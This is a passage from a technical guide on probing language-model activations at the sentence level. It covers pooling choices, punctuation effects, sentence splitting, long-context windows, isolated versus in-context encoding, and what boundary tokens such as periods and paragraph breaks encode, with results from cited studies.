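Two checks showed that the vectors nevertheless contain information beyond sentence length. The first was a partial correlation, which removes the part of the predictions and of the human counts that token count explains, and correlates what remains. It was between 0.40 and 0.49 for the probes and close to zero for the token count. The second check used 2,341 pairs of sentences with the same number of tokens. The probes ranked the sentence with more propositions higher in 67% to 71% of the pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

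The same project shows the danger of small samples, which is greater here because each input yields only one training example. Li and colleagues ran a pilot with 48 sentences, far fewer than the coordinates in each vector, and used the test sentences to rescale the vectors. The pilot suggested that a model from 2021 encoded much less about the count than a recent one, with partial correlations of 0.14 and 0.58 respectively. They retracted these results. With 5,062 training sentences and a separate test set, the older model had the highest partial correlation of the three models.

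Word content is harder to control than length. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) uses test items that each contain a sentence, a paraphrase and a distractor that shares many of the sentence's words but has a different meaning. For the sentence "The dog chased the cat", the paraphrase could be "The cat was chased by the dog" and the distractor "The cat chased the dog". The vectors pass if those of the sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor's.

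In ordinary decoders, mean vectors generally passed more often than last-token vectors. The advantage was clear on items that changed a name or other entity, and usually smaller on items that changed an object, an attribute or a relation. Embedding models passed nearly all the items that changed an entity, but still did poorly on items that changed only a colour or swapped the subject and object.

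These results favour the mean for measuring similarity, and *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) also reports a weaker signal from the last token in informal tests. The mean may not be the better choice for a trained probe, because a probe can learn to ignore coordinates that mainly serve to predict the next token, whereas distances depend on every coordinate. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), the mean carried useful information in earlier layers, but probes on the last token generally did better in deep layers, with an AUROC of about 0.8.

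A single word can also reverse how a probe ranks true and false statements. Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes from layer 4 onwards were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, meaning they ranked false statements above true ones. They may have detected only whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers generalised well to negated statements, a difference between layers that was not visible in the scores on statements without negation.

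Probing pooled sentence vectors can seem to confirm grammatical patterns that linguists don't recognise. In *LLMs Learn Constructions That Humans Do Not Know* (2025), probes identified such patterns with an accuracy that would normally count as evidence for a real construction. The study controlled for vocabulary but not for sentence length.

### The final period

"The soup was cold" and "The soup was cold." differ only in the final period, but last-token pooling takes the activation at "cold" in the first and at the period in the second. The model's predictions also differ at these tokens, since a period or "and" may follow "cold", while a new sentence is likely to follow the period. If only some sentences in a dataset end with a period, their vectors will differ from the rest for this reason alone. This is a bigger problem when the punctuation correlates with the label, because a probe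 for complaints, for example, could succeed by detecting exclamation marks.

The simplest solution is to end every sentence in the same way, as Poulis and colleagues do with a period. When the data contain both statements and questions, the analyst can subtract the average activation for each final token:

h′ᵢ = hᵢ − mean of hⱼ over all sentences j that end in the same token as sentence i.

*Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models* (Li and Kim, 2026) applies this correction before probing. The correction removes the average difference between sentences ending in periods and those ending in question marks, but the two groups could still differ in other ways, such as how widely their activations vary.

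### Grammaticality before, at and after the error

Grammaticality is a good test for sentence vectors because it belongs to the sentence as a whole, yet often depends on one word. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, took 50,000 sentences from existing text collections and made ungrammatical versions by inserting, deleting or shuffling tokens. They trained linear probes on the activations of the last token, usually a punctuation mark, in six decoders. On English tests of grammaticality, the probes outperformed the probability the model assigns to a sentence. Probability did better on pairs of grammatical sentences that differ only in plausibility.

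The probes therefore seem to detect more than how likely a sentence is. Their scores had rank correlations of only 0.09 to 0.47 with probability. But the last activation also contains information about probability, since a linear regression on it explained 51% to 68% of the variance in the average log-probability of a sentence's tokens. A less carefully tested probe at the same position could easily detect probability instead.

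Li and Kim asked where in the sentence the grammatical signal appears. They tested 25 decoders with 14 million to 14 billion parameters, using 40 sets of sentences in which annotators had marked the word that makes a sentence ungrammatical. In "These dogs likes to jump.", this critical word is "likes". They took activations from the final layer at three places:

- the token before the critical word ("dogs")
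- the critical word, averaged if it has several tokens
- the punctuation mark that ends the sentence

At each place, they subtracted the average activation for ungrammatical sentences from the average for grammatical ones. The difference is a direction θ, and the probe classifies a new sentence as grammatical if θ·h′ is positive. They counted a probe as successful if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels, by at least 5 percentage points.

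The token before the critical word is a check on the method. In a decoder, the activation at "dogs" is the same whether "like" or "likes" follows, so a probe could succeed there only by using some other cue. The probes found nothing beyond noise at this token, but in all 25 models some succeeded at the critical word and at the final punctuation mark. At the punctuation mark, the share of successful probes ranged from 7.8% in the smallest model to 94.4% in Llama-3.1-8B.

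More probes succeeded at the final punctuation mark than at the critical word, but the successful ones were more accurate at the critical word. The signal also seems to become more general by the end of the sentence. Li and Kim trained each probe on one of 40 sets of sentences and tested it on all 40 sets. Testing a probe on the type of error it was trained on raised accuracy by an average of 14.0% at the critical word, but only 6.6% at the punctuation mark. The critical word is therefore a good place to look for one kind of error, while the punctuation mark is better for detecting grammaticality in general.

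Sentence length and shared vocabulary explained part of the accuracy, but after Li and Kim removed the effects of both, accuracy stayed well above that of the shuffled controls. In a further test at the punctuation mark, they trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. This lowered average accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points for any model.

The larger models therefore carry the signal for grammaticality to the end of the sentence. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad warn analysts not to assume the same for truth. However, the comparison between positions holds only for the final layer. Wang and colleagues found that the middle layers generally worked best, and the best layer may differ between the critical word and the period.

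### Fitting and reading at the same positions

Li and Kim fitted a separate probe for each place and tested it at that same place. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* instead fitted one direction at the last token and used it to score every token. This method requires fewer probes, and a single high score could show where the property appears, but the poor max-pooling scores mentioned at the outset come from it. The texts were answers to questions (for truthfulness) and restaurant and business reviews (for sentiment). They can be longer than a sentence, but each has one label.

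The max and mean columns show the change from the last-token AUROC. The researchers fitted a new direction only for the mean.

| Property | Model | Last token | Max | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
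| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

The larger losses in the max column don't prove that the mismatch is the cause, because the max is also a different way of pooling, and nobody ran it with a direction fitted to all tokens. But a mismatch can cause losses this large. Suppose the last token scores 2 in positive texts and 0 in negative ones, so the direction separates them perfectly. The fitting didn't constrain the scores of other tokens, so "the" might score 3 in both kinds of text. The maximum is then 3 for every text that contains "the", whether positive or negative. Longer texts also have more tokens that could score high by accident, so the maximum can make length a cue again.

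Averaging doesn't avoid the problem. For any direction w, the score of the averaged activation equals the average of the token scores:

w · (h₁ + … + hₙ)/n = (w·h₁ + … + w·hₙ)/n.

A direction fitted at the last token would therefore mix in the same arbitrary scores from "the" and every other word. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found, for example, that probes trained on the last token confidently assign truth values to "the", "city" and "of" at the start of a statement. The probes were not trained on activations at those words, so their confidence there doesn't show that the model has already judged the statement.

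An analyst should therefore apply a probe at the same token positions used to fit it. To score every token, the analyst needs to train on activations from every token or take the maximum over tokens during training as well. The layer, the final punctuation and any averages subtracted beforehand should also match those used in fitting. If a probe was fitted at periods, its score at the last word of a sentence without a period can't be reliably interpreted.

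## Separating the sentences of a longer text

When an input contains several sentences, the analyst has to find the sentence boundaries and assign each token to a sentence before pooling each sentence's activations. A text too long for the model also has to be split, often into overlapping pieces that give some tokens two activations. The analyst also chooses whether the model reads each sentence alone or as part of the text, which determines what information the sentence's vector can contain.

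### Finding the sentence boundaries

If annotators have labelled the sentences, the analyst should use their boundaries, because the labels belong to those units. Otherwise the analyst needs a sentence splitter, a program that finds boundaries. The rule-based splitters in the toolkits Moses and spaCy split at every punctuation mark except those on a handwritten list of exceptions, such as abbreviations, according to *Where's the Point?* (2023). Consider this text:

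Dr. Lee asked, "Is it cold?" and left. The soup was cold.

The example has two sentences, but splitting at every period and question mark gives four pieces, the first of which is "Dr." Adding "Dr." to the exceptions leaves three. The question mark inside the quotation is harder to handle, because question marks often end sentences. Punkt, another splitter, learns abbreviations from unlabelled text, using clues such as their length and internal periods. It treats all remaining punctuation marks as boundaries, so it would also split at the question mark in the quotation.

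Legal texts contain many periods that don't end sentences, as in case names ("United States v."), abbreviations ("Corp.") and numbered lists. *Precise Legal Sentence Boundary Detection for Retrieval at Scale* (2025) presents two sentence splitters for legal texts that outperformed general-purpose tools on more than 25,000 documents.

Headings, list items and social media posts often end without punctuation. *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) points out that common splitters frequently miss these boundaries, even splitters that weren't meant to rely on punctuation. *Segment Any Text* (2024) offers a trained model that can find sentence boundaries in 85 languages, even in text without punctuation or capital letters.

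Splitting errors affect a probe because a missed boundary merges two sentences that may have different labels, and a false boundary gives a fragment such as "Dr." the label of a whole sentence. The analyst can quickly find many of these errors by reading the shortest and longest units that the splitter produced. The analyst also has to decide whether to treat a list as one unit or each item as a separate unit.

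### Assigning tokens to sentences

The overlap rule for words also works for sentences when their boundaries are stored as character offsets. Most tokens lie entirely within one sentence. A token that combines a period with a closing quotation mark or a line break still belongs to the sentence it ends.

A few tokens straddle a sentence boundary. If a writer leaves out a space, as in "The soup was cold.It was late.", a tokenizer might produce the token ".It". The majority rule assigns this token to the second sentence, so the first loses its period. This makes little difference to a mean over many tokens, but with last-token pooling it has the same effect as a missing final period. If the token were assigned to the first sentence instead, the start of the second sentence would affect the first sentence's vector. The simplest solution is to insert the missing space or exclude the sentence.

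Adding up token lengths is riskier than comparing offsets. *Late Chunking* (Günther, Mohr and colleagues, 2024) describes a procedure that adds up the lengths of successive tokens until the total reaches the length of the current chunk, then starts again from zero. This works if the chunks contain every character of the text. But suppose a splitter drops the space between the two sentences of "The trophy did not fit in the case. It was too big." The second sentence then has 15 characters, but so do the tokens " It", " was", " too" and " big", because " It" includes the dropped space. The procedure therefore ends the sentence before its period. Each further sentence can move the boundary by another character.

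Markers at the start and end of the text are not part of any sentence. Günther and colleagues include the opening markers in the mean of the first chunk and the closing markers in the mean of the last. For probing, leaving them out is better because a probe could use them to recognise first and last sentences.

### Texts longer than the model's window

A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can process at once. BERT's window is 512 tokens, but newer models can process much more. *Toward General Semantic Chunking* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to divide documents by topic. It processes about 13,000 tokens at once, which is enough for most of the paper's documents. However, one system described in *Findings of the Fourth Shared Task on Multilingual Coreference Resolution* (2025) still moved a 512-token window over each document.

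*BERT for Coreference Resolution* (2019) describes two ways to split a long text. Separate segments are simple, but tokens near the edge of a segment lose the context on the other side. Overlapping segments reduce this loss but give most tokens two activations.

Which copy is better depends on the model. Suppose windows of 512 tokens start every 256 tokens. Token 400 then has these two copies:

| Window | Tokens before it | Tokens after it |
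|---|---|---|
| 1–512 | 399 | 112 |
| 257–768 | 143 | 368 |

In a decoder, the copy from the earlier window is better because it can draw on more of the earlier text, and later text can't affect either copy. In an encoder, the copy from the later window is a little safer because it is farther from the nearest edge of its window. Günther and colleagues always keep the copy from the earlier window and use the overlap in the later window only as context.

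The analyst can also combine a token's two vectors. *BERT for Coreference Resolution* interpolates between them, coordinate by coordinate. Wu and colleagues, whose windows overlap by about 10%, average the predictions. For a linear probe, averaging the vectors gives the same score as averaging the scores, as it did for mean pooling. With any method, windows should start and end between sentences, so that no sentence is split across two runs.

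### Encoding sentences alone or together

There are three common ways to get activations for the sentences of a text:

- Isolated encoding runs the model on each sentence alone.
- In-context encoding runs the model once on the whole text, then takes the activations at each sentence's positions.
- Concatenated isolated encodings come from running the model on each sentence alone and joining the resulting token activations in their original order.

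The third method gives a probe the whole text as input, but each sentence's activations contain no information from the other sentences. If the probe detects a connection between two sentences, it has to compute that connection itself.

In "The trophy did not fit in the case. It was too big.", the first sentence has nine tokens and the second has five, if the tokenizer keeps each word whole. Adding or removing one sentence affects the other as follows:

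| Model | "The trophy did not fit in the case." | "It was too big." |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder | The same with or without the second sentence | Depends on the first sentence |
| Encoder | Depends on the second sentence | Depends on the first sentence |

For the first sentence, isolated and in-context encoding therefore give identical activations in a decoder, apart from rounding.

When the second sentence is encoded in context, attention can bring in information about the trophy and the case. But a decoder's activation at "It" can't indicate which of them is meant, because that depends on the last word, which comes later. If the sentence ended in "small" instead of "big", "It" would refer to the case, but the activation at "It" would be exactly the same. On a balanced set of such pairs, a probe at "It" in a decoder can do no better than guessing. The earliest position where a probe could succeed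 is "big". In an encoder, the activation at "It" can depend on "big", so a probe at "It" could succeed.

An analyst who compared the two kinds of model at the pronoun might conclude that the decoder doesn't resolve the reference, when the probe was reading the decoder's activations too early.

### Measuring the effect of context

The difference between a sentence's two vectors measures how much the surrounding text changes its representation. Let cₖ be the in-context vector of sentence k and iₖ its isolated vector, both from the same layer and the same pooling function. One measure is the cosine distance,

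effect(k) = 1 − cos(cₖ, iₖ),

which in a decoder is always 0 for the first sentence.

Some differences between the two runs are unrelated to meaning. If the analyst drops the preceding space, the isolated sentence may start with the token "It" instead of " It". Both runs should have the same start marker.

Encoding a sentence in isolation can also change its position numbers, which normally restart for every piece, as they do when *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) encodes a document in chunks. Restarting them alone has no effect in a model that uses only relative positions, because the distances within the sentence stay the same. In a model with absolute positions, the analyst can give the isolated sentence the position numbers it has in the full text.

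Another control is to replace the context with unrelated text of the same length, such as "The waiter soon came back with the bill." If this moves the second sentence's vector as far as the trophy sentence does, the change may have little to do with the trophy.

Some studies use the model's input layer to represent words without context. *Decoding silent reading from non-invasive EEG* (2026) runs Llama-3.1-8B on the full text, takes the activation at each word's last subword in a middle layer, and compares it with the input vector of the same subword. The input vector is unaffected by both the word's own sentence and the other sentences, so separating their influences requires running the model on each sentence alone.

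Removing one sentence at a time can show which parts of the context matter. *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (2026) did this for 20 works of English fiction and 20 TED talks, and measured how much harder the text became for a model to predict. The effect of a sentence's position was almost entirely explained by its distance from the predicted text. The first one or two sentences of fiction mattered slightly more than their distance would suggest, perhaps because they introduce the characters. The same procedure works for activations if the analyst measures the change in a sentence's vector instead of in the predictions.

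### When context helps

Much of the evidence on isolated and in-context vectors comes from search systems, which represent each passage by a vector and look for passages whose vectors are close to the query's. Günther and colleagues encoded sentences from an article about Berlin both in isolation and in context, and measured their similarity to the vector for "Berlin". For a sentence that begins with "The city", the similarity was 0.75 in isolation and 0.85 in context. For the sentence that names Berlin, it was 0.85 both times.

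The model may have connected "The city" with Berlin, but it may also have mixed information about Berlin into every sentence of the article. A second example suggests that this mixing does occur. For five sentences about a company, the similarity to a question about its revenue growth ranged from 0.52 to 0.85 in isolation, but only from 0.80 to 0.85 in context, although the sentence with the answer rose from second to first place. *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed* (2026) also warns that added context may make the passages of one document harder to tell apart.

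*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) shows both effects in a larger test. The table gives scores for passage search with an encoder based on ModernBERT, where 100 means that the right passages always come first.

| Collection | Isolated | In context |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 19.1 | 54.6 |
| Geography | 56.2 | 89.6 |
| Insurance | 12.4 | 41.0 |
| COVID-19 research | 61.7 | 40.0 |

The first two collections require context by design, because a language model removed the subject's name from every passage except the first of each document. The COVID-19 questions often match technical terms in a single passage, so the rest of the document mostly adds noise. Additional training raised the in-context score on that collection to 56.0, but an analyst who studies a frozen model can't train it further.

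Encoding a sentence in context therefore suits labels that depend on other sentences, while encoding it in isolation can work better when the label depends only on the sentence's own words. But the search scores rely on distances, and a trained probe might ignore some of the noise that lowers those scores.

### Full text and separate sentences in news reports

In *Probing Representations for Document-level Event Extraction*, Wang, Du and Cardie (2023) used trained probes to compare the two ways of encoding. Their data came from MUC, a collection of 1,700 news reports about events such as bombings and kidnappings. An extraction system has to fill in a form for each event with its type, perpetrators, victims, targets and weapons. These details may be spread over the whole report.

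Wang and colleagues trained three systems on this task. DyGIE++ scores spans of text and the relations between them, GTT generates the completed forms, and TANL rewrites the text with the answers marked in it. The first two use BERT as their encoder, and TANL uses T5. After training, they ran each encoder on the full reports and on each sentence separately, then joined the sentences' activations. They trained eight probes on both versions and on the full-text activations of BERT without extraction training.

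The table gives their accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. "Full" is the full-text version, and "Sent." is the sentence-by-sentence version. A participant is a span of text that fills a role, such as victim, in an event.

| What the probe predicts | DyGIE++ Full | DyGIE++ Sent. | GTT Full | GTT Sent. | TANL Full | TANL Sent. | BERT Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of words | 58.6 | 57.4 | 58.6 | 55.8 | 54.2 | 34.3 | 65.5 |
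| Number of sentences | 47.0 | 58.9 | 46.3 | 58.9 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 45.0 |
| Whether a span is a participant | 87.1 | 87.5 | 88.3 | 88.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 87.8 |
| A participant's role | 83.8 | 85.6 | 88.5 | 88.0 | 86.8 | 87.0 | 86.1 |
| Whether two participants are the same entity | 64.7 | 69.2 | 66.7 | 69.5 | 66.6 | 65.6 | 75.7 |
| Whether two participants are in the same event | 60.5 | 56.7 | 60.4 | 57.5 | 57.8 | 53.5 | 60.4 |
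| Type of event | 73.6 | 67.9 | 66.4 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 59.8 | 74.0 |
| Number of events | 67.2 | 67.0 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 65.8 | 67.0 | 63.5 |

(The paper's main table swaps the labels for "same event" and "type of event", so that 73.6 and 67.9 appear as same-event scores. The labels here follow the more detailed table in its appendix, which fits the paper's statement that extraction training lowered accuracy on event types.)

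Full-text encoding helped the systems connect participants with events. It raised scores on the same-event task by 2.4 to 5.6 points for all three systems after each of four lengths of training, though the scores are still low for a question with two possible answers.

Encoding sentences separately gave better results with DyGIE++ and GTT on coreference, the task of deciding whether two mentions refer to the same entity. This seems odd, since coreference often depends on context. Wang and colleagues conclude that encoders like BERT may not use information across sentences well.

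The coreference results are too noisy to support much of that conclusion. For GTT, the two scores had standard deviations of 1.9 and 5.0 points across runs, which is large compared with the 2.8-point gap between them, and the full-text version was slightly ahead after the shortest training. For DyGIE++, separate sentences led more consistently, by 4 to 6 points after every length of training. But BERT without extraction training scored 75.7 on full texts, well above all the trained systems, so the training seems to have lowered the scores more than the choice of encoding did. Wang and colleagues didn't run this BERT on separate sentences, which would have shown whether context hurts coreference before extraction training.

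### Other explanations for the result

The encoders' limit of 512 tokens doesn't explain the coreference result on its own, because Wang and colleagues cut both versions of long reports to the same length. But length does matter for counting events. Separate sentences did better by 1.5 to 3.1 points in reports of more than about 430 words, while full texts did better by 1.0 to 2.3 points in reports of 210 to 420 words, so a single average hides the effect of length.

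The choice of position may have affected the coreference scores more. The probes represented each mention by the activation at its first token, which in "the trophy" is "the". An encoder can bring information about "trophy" to that position, but the results for Finnish nouns showed that it doesn't do so reliably. Perhaps the activation at "the" represents the noun more clearly when the input is one sentence than when the encoder also attends to hundreds of other tokens. Repeating the comparison with the mean activation over each mention would test whether the choice of position affected the scores.

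Separate encoding also leaves traces of the sentence boundaries. BERT's position numbers restart with each sentence, and its tokenizer normally adds a marker before and after each input. A probe could count these traces without any representation of the text's structure. This may be why accuracy at predicting the number of sentences rose by about 12 points for the two systems based on BERT. It didn't rise for TANL, whose T5 encoder uses relative positions. The traces might also help a probe count events, because longer reports could contain more events.

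Finally, two mentions of the same entity often share words. Isolated vectors may stay closer to the words themselves, which would make it easier to match one "guerrillas" with another. Testing the probe separately on pairs with no words in common would show how much it relies on shared words.

For decoders, the closest comparison uses predictions rather than activations. *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference* (Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues, 2026) varied how much preceding text GPT-2 could read, from 1 to 1,023 tokens, and tested how well its predictions explained the time people spend reading each word. The fit was generally best with 500 to 1,000 tokens. Replacing repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns, which hides who or what each mention refers to, reduced the advantage of long contexts by 20% to 40%. GPT-2's predictions therefore depend on links between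 mentions in different sentences, but the experiment doesn't show which activations contain those links.

### Properties that lie in no single sentence

"It" and "The trophy" refer to the same thing, which is a property of the pair rather than of either sentence alone. To probe for such a property, the analyst has to combine vectors from several places, usually by making one vector for each mention or sentence and joining them end to end.

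A linear probe on the joined vectors can't test whether two mentions match. It computes a(x) + b(y), where a is its score for the first mention and b its score for the second. Suppose each mention is either "trophy" or "case", with the same vector wherever it occurs. The scores of the two matching pairs add up to

a(trophy) + b(trophy) + a(case) + b(case),

and so do the scores of the two pairs that don't match. The probe therefore can't score both matching pairs above a threshold and both others below it. It needs a hidden layer or an extra input, such as the product of the two vectors in each coordinate. A linear probe that fails at coreference may fail for this reason alone.

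Linguists call all the mentions of the same entity in a text a coreference chain. A chain of ten mentions yields 45 pairs, while a chain of two yields one, so a few long chains can dominate the data. Taking the same number of pairs from each chain avoids this. Events need similar treatment because their participants may appear in different sentences. Wang and colleagues paired participants and asked whether both belonged to the same event, so they didn't need a word such as "exploded" to stand for the event.

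Discourse relations connect sentences or clauses, for example as cause and result. In *Discourse Probing of Pretrained Language Models*, Koto, Lau and Baldwin (2021) tested seven small models on identifying these relations and on other tasks. For most tasks, they made one vector per sentence, averaging its activations for five of the models and using the CLS activation for BERT and ALBERT. They then joined the vectors and trained a small neural network on them.

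Probes picked the next sentence out of four candidates with at least 80% accuracy for nearly all the models. They did much worse at restoring the order of three to seven shuffled sentences, where the rank correlation with the correct order reached only about 0.4 and fell as the number of sentences grew. Choosing the next sentence may require little more than recognising the topic, which doesn't help with ordering sentences that all share it. GPT-2, the only pure decoder, did worse than the best encoders, perhaps partly because averaging a decoder's activations favours early words.

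In *Probing LLMs for Multilingual Discourse Generalization Through a Unified Label Set*, Eichin, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 23 newer decoders in 13 languages. They ran each model on whole documents but probed its attention weights instead of its activations. For each attention head, they took the largest weight within the first span, within the second, and between the two. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads therefore gives 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 numbers, however long the spans are. They split documents of more than 4,000 tokens into overlapping windows, and fewer than 0.2% of the relations did not fit into one window.

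The probe chose among 17 relations. It reached 49.1% on a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, and about 58% on the best model. An older system, trained specifically for this task on all the datasets together, reached 47.9%, though separate versions of it for each dataset scored 17.8 points higher. The middle layers generally worked best across languages. These results show that attention weights in decoders carry information about discourse relations. Eichin and colleagues didn't run the two spans without the rest of the document, so it's unclear how much the rest contributed. Length could also be a cue, as with max pooling, so a probe given only the lengths of the spans would be a useful baseline.

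Other methods need no trained probe. *Perturbed Masking* (2020) changes one part of a document at a time, measures the effect on BERT's representation of each other part, and reconstructs the document's structure from the resulting table of influences. This worked reasonably well for neighbouring parts.

Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, used patching to find out which parts of GPT-2 medium process discourse relations. The model had to complete "Bob is hungry so" or "Bob is hungry but" with one of two endings: "he goes to the canteen" or "the canteen is closed". Changing only the connecting word reverses the right answer. For every connection between two components of the model, Miao and Kan estimated how much the output would change if they replaced its value in the "but" run with the value from the "so" run:

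g ≈ (z_so − z_but) · ∇L.

Here z is the output of the component where the connection starts, and ∇L measures how sensitive the result is to changes at the component where the connection ends. This approximation made the search about a thousand times faster than patching every connection.

Patching about 200 connections restored roughly 90% of the full model's preference for the right ending. Patching the same number of random connections restored almost none of it. With connections from a circuit that GPT-2 uses to complete sentences with the right name, the restored preference levelled off at around 50%, so part of the effect comes from more general abilities. Miao and Kan associate the lower layers with features such as word meaning and coreference, and the upper layers with the discourse relations themselves.

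This is stronger evidence than a probe provides, because changing the connections changes the model's answer. But Miao and Kan had first trained the model on the task, the prompt listed both endings, and a connecting word always marked the relation. In "The trophy did not fit in the case. It was too big.", no word such as "because" marks the second sentence as the reason for the first, so the model may process that relation differently.

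## What the tokens at sentence boundaries store

Character offsets show which sentence a period belongs to, but not whether the analyst should use its activation. Although a period has hardly any meaning of its own, in a decoder it is the first position at which the text shows that the sentence is over. In "The soup was cold.", for example, the sentence could still continue with "but delicious" after "cold". If models gather a sentence's content at the boundary token, the token that ends a sentence or paragraph, then an analyst who drops it may lose the most complete activation.

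Evidence for this idea comes from three kinds of experiment. Researchers can try to decode the sentence from the period's activation, which shows whether the information is present. They can remove or replace that activation, which shows whether the model's answers depend on it. They can also keep the boundary tokens and erase everything else, which shows whether those tokens are enough.

These experiments can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model stores the complaint about the soup at both "cold" and the period, and can use either copy. The complaint can then be decoded from the period, and the copy there is enough on its own, but removing it doesn't hurt the model's performance because the model can still use the copy at "cold". If each position stored only half of the complaint, removing either half would hurt performance, and neither half would be enough on its own.

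### Rebuilding a sentence from its period

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to rebuild whole sentences from the activation at the period alone. They tested five layers in each of seven decoder language models, from GPT-2-XL to Gemma-3-27B. For each layer and type of text, they trained a small transformer to reconstruct the text before the period from that one activation. A reconstruction counted as correct only if every word matched.

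| Text before the period | Example | Exact reconstructions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple sentence | The spy helped the poet | 100% |
| List of three to five nouns | lion, trouble, kindness, pepper, rubber | usually above 85% |
| Complex sentence | The polite runner avoided the magician after the sailor hired the photographer | usually above 50% |

The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because the simple sentences used only 80 nouns and 16 verbs. These allow about 100,000 combinations, and 17 yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of them. An activation with thousands of numbers can easily store that much. The complex sentences are a better test, though they also use a small vocabulary.

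McCoy and colleagues then asked how the activation encodes word order. They approximated it with the formula

W(Σᵢ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b,

where fᵢ is a learned vector for a word and rᵢ is one for its position. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other, and W and b turn the resulting table into a vector of the right size. Suppose "spy" is (2, 1), "poet" is (0, 3), the subject position is (1, 0) and the object position is (0, 1). Simply adding the two word vectors gives (2, 4) whoever helped whom. With the formula, the table before W and b has rows (2, 0) and (1, 3) if the spy is the subject, and (0, 2) and (3, 1) if the poet is.

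The approximation worked well when positions were counted from both ends of the sentence. For complex sentences, grammatical positions such as "subject of the main clause" worked clearly worse. The period therefore seems to store mainly word order. The program that reconstructed complex sentences was more accurate with the approximations than with the real activations, which McCoy and colleagues attribute to noise in the real ones.

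These tests used a separately trained program to read the information, so they don't show that the language model itself uses it, as the paper acknowledges. They also don't show that periods are special, because they didn't compare periods with other positions.

A further experiment with GPT-OSS-20b suggests that information about earlier words accumulates at every position. McCoy and colleagues replaced the input's activations with approximations in every layer and had the model answer questions in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. In the best approximation, each token's activation encoded that token and all the tokens before it. With it, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original on all six tasks.

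They also edited the model's activations to change or move a word. They subtracted the formula's vector for the word in its position, then added the vector for the new word or position. To change a word, it was nearly enough to edit the activations at its own position. But to move an adjective from the object to the subject, for example, they generally had to edit later positions too. So the identity of a word seems to stay fairly local, while information about the sentence's structure is spread over many tokens.

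### Which tokens carry the earlier text

Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, did compare different kinds of token. They combined a token's activations from all layers into one vector eᵢ and trained a copy of the language model to reconstruct everything before that token. Their score is

Cᵢ = −log P(w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁ | eᵢ),

where w₁ to wᵢ₋₁ are the earlier tokens. A low score means that the activation makes the earlier text easy to reconstruct. On fragments of Wikipedia articles, punctuation marks and determiners such as "the" had the lowest scores, and nouns were among the worst. The pattern held across models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families.

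English sentences often end in a noun, so an analyst who leaves out the period and uses the last word may be replacing one of the best positions with one of the worst. But the result for "the" shows that the period's advantage is not specific to sentence boundaries. Perhaps predicting what comes after "the" or a period requires broad information about the context, because so many different words can follow. The experiment doesn't test that explanation.

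The score covers the whole preceding text, so it doesn't show how well a token represents its own sentence. The copy of the language model can also fill gaps with plausible guesses, so comparisons between tokens are more informative than any single reconstruction.

### Paragraph breaks and the text to come

A boundary token also has to help predict what follows. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tested how much the blank line between two paragraphs reveals about the next one. They let Llama-3.2-3B write texts and saved its activations at the blank lines, then used two methods to turn these into text:

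- The continuation method copies the activations from all layers into a prompt that is otherwise empty, and lets the model continue writing.
- The mapping method trains a linear map from the activations to the vectors of a text autoencoder, a system that can convert a vector back into text.

They compared the results with the paragraph that the model had originally written, using the cosine similarity between vectors from an embedding model.

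| Source of the compared text | Mean similarity |
|---|---|
| A blank line with no other context | 0.20 |
| Continuation method | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the real paragraph | 0.50 |
| Mapping method | 0.55 |
| The full preceding text | 0.82 |

The activation at the blank line is thus about as useful as seeing the next five tokens. It mostly conveys the topic. A language model rated 76% of the texts from the mapping method as at least in a related field, but only 3% as sharing details with supporting facts. The continuation method reached that level of detail in 15% of cases, but it missed the topic more often.

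To find out where the upcoming topic appears, Pochinkov and colleagues applied the continuation method to Gemma-2-9B at the ten tokens on either side of the blank line. Across 20 pairs of topics, similarity to the second paragraph averaged 0.12 before the blank line, 0.48 at it and 0.65 after it. In one example, a text that moves from blockchain to Mayan architecture, similarity to the first topic fell from about 0.5 to between 0.2 and 0.3 at the blank line.

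The model may have had information about the second topic before the blank line, despite the low score there. The method tests what the model would write next, and in the middle of a paragraph the model would normally finish that paragraph. When Pochinkov and colleagues put a blank line in place of the token five positions before the real break, the similarity was already 0.45, compared with 0.62 at the real break. The break itself may therefore trigger part of the shift, though the effect varied widely and they conclude that it doesn't occur in general.

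The activation at a blank line is a poor representation of the paragraph before it, because it may describe the next paragraph better. Tokenizers can also make it hard to separate the blank line from the end of the paragraph. Pochinkov and colleagues note that Llama 3 merges a period and the following blank line into one token, which is why they used Gemma to test individual positions.

### Removing or replacing the stored content

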